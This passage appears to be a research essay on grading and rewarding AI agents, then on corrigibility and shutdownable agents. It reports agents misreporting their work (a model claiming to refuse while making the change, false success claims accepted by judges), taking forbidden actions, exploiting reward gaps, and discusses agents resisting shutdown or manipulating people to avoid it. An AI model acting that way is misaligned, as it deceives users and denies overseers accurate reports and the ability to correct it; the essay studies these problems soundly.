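Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In shopping, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower clean success rate.

Many of the violations were false statements. In the airline tasks, 55% of Mistral's violations were misreported data or policy, including invented flight details and wrong refund totals. A customer who hears the wrong refund rule may make a bad decision, even if the final database is correct. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy forbids.

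Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This check shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Their measure also gives a small misstatement the same weight as a forbidden refund.

They also found faults in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent could not carry it out. When the correct outcome was an unchanged database, the agent got credit by accident.

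### When the transcript looks safe

Reading the trace can also miss damage that comparing states would find. In 12 of 16 runs of the task that required the board's approval, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused to make the change but made it anyway. Comparing the databases showed the damage, but Khurdi argues that graders who rely on the transcript would score these runs as safe refusals. A grader who examined every tool call might also notice the change, so the main danger is trusting the agent's own account.

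This behavior occurred mostly in one model family, though Khurdi had expected it to be common. Two other models damaged the same task in a combined 16 runs, and only one of those runs included a false refusal.

Language models that grade traces sometimes accept the agent's claims too readily. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 automatic judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. Every judge had a precision below 70%, which means that more than 30% of the runs it called successful were failures. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then falsely wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

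Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. The judges used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Any check applies to one run at a time, and an agent may behave differently in the next. Khurdi found that no model caused damage in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the board-approval task, so a single-run test would miss the problem 84% of the time. Bringing the chance of seeing no damage below 5% would take about 18 runs, since (27/32)¹⁸ ≈ 0.047. Success also varied between runs in ThinkingBox, where Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks.

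### Why matching a reference rejects good work

A simple way to score a run against a reference sequence is to pair up matching calls. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a scheme in which *precision* is the share of the agent's calls that match one in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's calls that the agent made. The agent that searched by date and canceled the fourth meeting made two calls, one of which was in the reference. Its precision and recall are both 50%, although it did the job correctly.

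The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If a task requires five lookups that can come in any order, 120 orders are correct, but a strict match accepts only one. For this reason, *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes existing evaluators for relying mostly on a single reference path.

Developers can make action matching less strict. AuditKIT allows a reference to include several valid sequences, and AgentSkiller accepts independent calls in any order and ignores harmless extra searches. But someone still has to think of the valid sequences in advance. A good match also doesn't prove that the agent succeeded, because a list of calls doesn't show whether the agent used what it found.

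A check on results can have the same fault if it defines the result too narrowly. One web task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the official check accepts only the park's name. Lù and colleagues found that the official checks in their benchmarks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. When the checks accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time.

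These errors can change which agent looks better. On one set of web tasks, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o according to the official checks (29.5% versus 25.6%), but a lower one according to the experts (33.3% versus 42.3%).

Whole-state comparison can also reject good work if a task has more than one acceptable final state. Cao and colleagues found airline tasks in which the agent chose a legitimate alternative but was marked as failing because the database didn't match the expected one.

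### When the check becomes the reward

When a check serves as the reward, an agent can learn to exploit its gaps, like the terminal agents that learned to declare tasks finished too early. The four checks leave different openings:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fields | Whether the requested change happened | Every other change | Correct results in an unexpected form |
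| Whole state | All lasting changes to the records it covers | Skipped confirmations, false statements, changes later undone | Legitimate alternative endings |
| Reference sequence | Missing, different or extra tool calls | Messages to the user, automatic changes by the database | Other valid routes |
| Trace rules | Violations of the rules on the list | Faults that no rule covers, damage the trace doesn't show | Harmless departures from procedure |

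In the meeting task, a reward based on named fields gives an agent full reward for canceling all ten meetings. Training may even favor this if it takes fewer steps than finding the right date.

A reward for matching a reference can push an agent toward too many calls or too few. Suppose a task needs four calls. An agent that makes 20 calls, including the right four, has perfect recall but a precision of only 20%. An agent that makes one correct call and stops has perfect precision but a recall of 25%. The experiments in *ASTRA* (2026) tested rewards of both kinds. With recall alone, agents made more and more calls until training collapsed. With precision alone, they became too cautious, and training again collapsed later on. Training was stable with the F1 score, which combines the two:

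F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent with 20 calls therefore scores 0.33, the agent with one call scores 0.40, and an agent that makes exactly the right four calls scores 1.

F1 balances the number of calls but still doesn't accept other valid routes. *TIER* (2026) reports that rewards based on a reference route failed on longer tasks because they penalized valid alternatives, and that rewards for the final outcome alone failed because they gave too little feedback. Its own reward gives partial credit for calls that have the right format and run without errors, plus credit for a correct answer, without comparing the agent's route with a reference.

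*EnvFactory* (2026) keeps the reference but combines it with a check of the final state:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

Here R_traj measures the match with the reference calls, R_state measures whether the final database is right, and P_length penalizes long sequences. We can try this on the meeting task with α = 0.5, leaving out the length penalty and using the share of matching calls as R_traj:

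| What the agent does | R_traj | R_state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the series, asks, cancels the fourth meeting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the series, cancels the fourth meeting without asking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searches by date, asks, cancels the fourth meeting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Opens the series, asks, cancels all ten meetings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The combined reward correctly ranks canceling the whole series last. But neither of its two checks can detect a skipped confirmation, so the agent that skipped it scores as high as the one that asked, and higher than the agent that asked but found the meeting by another route.

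A whole-state check can still be a useful reward. Li and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, using ThinkingBox's check results as the reward, and its success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. The reward and the score came from the same kind of check, so the gain doesn't show whether the model became more or less likely to ask before acting.

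To reward an agent for asking for confirmation, developers have to add a rule about the trace. A program can test whether a confirmation came before a cancellation, but checking whether the agent was honest or followed the user's wishes usually requires a language model. If that model tends to rate the agent's own account as true, training may teach the agent to write more convincing accounts.

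## Can a rule about the path be rewritten as a rule about the state?

A whole-state check on a calendar misses a skipped confirmation because the calendar looks the same whether or not the confirmation took place. If the company also logged confirmations, the log would be part of the state and the same check would catch the omission. One could therefore object that the difference between states and paths depends only on what the designers chose to record.

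Technically, the objection is right. If the robot in the toy room can replace a broken vase with an identical one, it can drive through the vase, put out a new one and finish in (5, 2, whole), the same state it would reach by taking the detour. But if the state also includes a flag that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when a vase breaks, the robot that replaced the vase finishes in (5, 2, whole, 1), and the one that went around finishes in (5, 2, whole, 0). The rule "never break the vase" then becomes "finish at the door with the flag at 0".

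Any rule about the path can be rewritten as a rule about the state by including the full history (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) in the state at step *t*. Two different paths then never end in the same state, so a list of acceptable paths is also a list of acceptable final states.

Designers usually need far less than the full history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. This reward is *non-Markovian*, meaning it depends on more than the latest state and action. If the state also records whether a request is still open, the reward becomes Markovian and ordinary learning algorithms work. The paper notes that such an addition exists in all but pathological cases.

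A *reward machine*, a standard format for this kind of memory, has a finite set of memory states and rules for moving between them. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, then platinum or gold, and then reach a market. Five memory states are enough to record its progress. But a finite memory can't count without limit, so reward machines can't express rewards that depend on how many times the agent has visited a place, according to *Reward Machines* (2020).

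### What the record costs

The flag increases the number of states in the toy room from 29 to 43: 14 with the original vase whole, 14 with a replacement and 15 with a broken vase. Flags recording whether the robot has visited each of the fifteen squares would have 32,768 possible settings. A full record of 20 moves would have about a trillion possible values. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

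The record also has to be trustworthy. If a camera sets the flag, the robot can keep it at 0 by blocking the camera before it breaks the vase. Reviewing the whole path also relies on recordings, which the robot could interfere with too. But a final-state check accepts any run that leaves the flag at 0, while a reviewer who watches the full recording might notice the robot driving up to the camera.

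Finally, specifying the task by example means including the record in the example. A photograph of the robot at the door doesn't show whether the vase behind it is the original. The trainer would have to add a log with no breakages in it, and the learner would still have to learn that the log matters and the lamp doesn't. If the state contains the whole history, a single target state is a complete demonstration, and matching it exactly means repeating every step.

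So the objection replaces the choice between states and paths with a choice about how much of the past to include in the state. Designers who forgot about the vase won't have added a flag for it.

### A task that needs memory

Many rules about the path need no flag, because trainers can give rewards at every step. A penalty of 5 at the moment the vase breaks still counts even if the robot replaces the vase later. Rules that connect one step with another are harder to express. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no reward based only on states and actions can capture the task.

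Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. An agent alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The task is to use a different button in each room, and it doesn't matter which button goes with which room.

Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two buttons in the left room, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards in the right room. These are the totals for one visit to each room:

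| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | Button 2 | Yes | L₁ + R₂ |
| Button 2 | Button 1 | Yes | L₂ + R₁ |
| Button 1 | Button 1 | No | L₁ + R₁ |
| Button 2 | Button 2 | No | L₂ + R₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No reward can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable totals would then have a larger sum. For example, a reward of 1 for button 1 on the left and for button 2 on the right gives the acceptable policies 2 and 0, while the unacceptable ones get 1 each. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies both right-room rewards by the same number.

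The proof also covers preferences over trajectories, because the four rows are the four possible two-step trajectories. Abel and colleagues mention a more familiar task with the same problem, in which an agent must keep moving in one direction across a grid but may choose any direction.

Designers can solve the problem by adding a small memory to the state. If the state includes the last button pressed, they can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that reward machines can express an ordering of policies in a two-state case like this one, while ordinary rewards can't. The rewriting is therefore still possible despite the theorem, which identifies tasks for which designers have to do it.

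Demonstrations have the same limit. Suppose half the demonstrators press 1 and then 2, and the other half press 2 and then 1. In each room, the recordings show each button half the time, so a clone without memory presses buttons at random and breaks the rule in half its rounds. GAIL's classifier couldn't distinguish the clone from the demonstrators, because its input is one state-action pair at a time, and the clone produces each pair exactly as often as they do.

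Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies within a set became more different from each other.

Designers can find out whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's total reward is its occupancy measure multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to earn more than another gives a linear inequality. A standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none do. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so designers may have to redo the reward when the environment changes.

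### What does the trained agent want?

Flags, reward machines and the proof about the two rooms concern what trainers can specify. People use much the same vocabulary in another dispute, about what an agent ends up wanting after training. What an agent wants can differ from what its trainers specified, as in goal misgeneralization, where an agent pursues something that merely accompanied the reward. An agent that learned only by copying actions might also pick up the demonstrator's aims, if representing those aims helps it predict the actions.

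In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that an agent that cares only about the distant future has a reason to resist correction. He used a common example in the field, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If people shut it down, there will be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. An agent that lets people shut it down or change its goals, and doesn't try to influence their decision, is called *corrigible*.

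An agent with an added preference for people to be in control at some future date could still take control now and hand it back just before that date, much as the robot breaks the vase and puts out a new one. "People remain in control" describes the whole period, so Byrnes sketched an agent that scores each plan on how many paperclips it leads to and how well it fits that idea, then combines the scores. He left open how the agent would learn the idea and what it would do in strange situations where the idea no longer clearly applies.

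One critic replied that the world is full of records that can serve as the flag, so a preference about what happens now can be a preference about what a logbook will contain years later. Byrnes answered that an agent will tamper with the logbook if it can, and will then behave like any other agent that cares only about the future. If it can't, Byrnes argued, the logbook is just how the designers gave the agent a preference about history.

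Another critic objected that preferences over histories are still preferences about consequences. Suppose an agent ranks possible histories like this, from best to worst:

1. Nobody presses the off switch.
2. Someone presses it and the agent shuts down.
3. Someone presses it and the agent keeps running.

This agent shuts down when someone presses the switch, but it also has a reason to talk people out of pressing it. People want the agent to shut down *if* they decide to press, and a single history doesn't show what would have happened if they had decided differently. Byrnes suggested also giving low scores to histories that contain manipulation. The result then depends more on the agent's idea of manipulation, which the agent also has to learn.

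### Do preferences over histories favor power?

The same critic cited a mathematical result that preferences over histories can favor gaining power even more than preferences over states do. To see why, suppose an agent first chooses between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it makes ten more choices, each between two visible events. Staying on then allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories of events, while shutting down allows one.

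If we give every history a random value, shutting down is best in only one of 1,025 cases. If the agent instead cares only about the final state, and there are four possible final states besides being shut down, giving those five states random values makes shutting down best in one of five cases. Caring about histories gives the agent more ways to benefit from keeping its options open.

The effect disappears if a history also includes the agent's own commands. After shutting down, the agent could in principle keep issuing commands that do nothing, so shutting down and staying on each allow 1,024 histories, and random values favor neither. So whether preferences over histories encourage an agent to seek power depends on what the histories include. These calculations also assume that preferences are drawn at random, but training doesn't produce them that way.

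Without some such restriction, we can't infer anything about an agent's behavior from the fact that it has preferences over histories. Rohin Shah showed this in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any policy earns the highest possible score under a rule that awards 1 point whenever the agent does what that policy would do after the same history, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a score of this kind, and so does one that breaks every vase it encounters.

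AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* takes the usual argument for maximizing expected value to start from whatever an agent already cares about. On that reading, a score that an observer makes up afterwards is irrelevant, because it doesn't show that a twitching robot cares about twitching. Similarly, a preference about paths can always be rewritten on paper as a preference about states, but the result may be far too complicated for anyone to train into an agent or for an agent to learn by accident.

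### Preferences that ignore the agent's lifespan

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), which is a much narrower restriction on what the agent wants. A trajectory here runs until the agent is shut down, so its length is the agent's lifespan.

By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose a POST-agent likes paperclips. Given two 20-step trajectories, it always chooses the one with more paperclips. Given a 10-step trajectory with 5 paperclips and a 20-step trajectory with 50, it chooses at random, even if the 50 becomes 5 million. No single score per trajectory could produce these choices, because the 10-step trajectory would have to tie with both 20-step trajectories, yet the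 agent prefers the one with 5 million paperclips to the one with 50.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes the agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each lifespan is. Suppose an agent can spend one paperclip's worth of wire on blocking its off switch:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
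|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 3 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the switch, because it expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 paperclips if it does and 7 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent ignores the last column and leaves the switch alone, because doing so yields one more paperclip at either length. But the switch is protected only because blocking it means fewer paperclips at each length. If the agent could block it by seizing a warehouse full of wire, it might get more paperclips at both lengths, and it would then have a reason to block the switch.

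To train such an agent, the designers lower its reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. An agent with a memory could alternate between lengths, but one without a memory does best by choosing at random. The reward thus depends on a history that the designers keep out of the agent's state, which is the opposite of adding a flag to record it. Thornley reports that the method has worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents. He expects POST to be easier to teach than human values because it works with almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length, including a preference for paperclips.

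A standard objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Through a series of trades, it may end up paying for something it could have had for free, so a capable agent might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's preferences between its present options then depend on what happened earlier. Thornley thinks this hardly matters for a machine, as long as designers can train it to stick to its plans.
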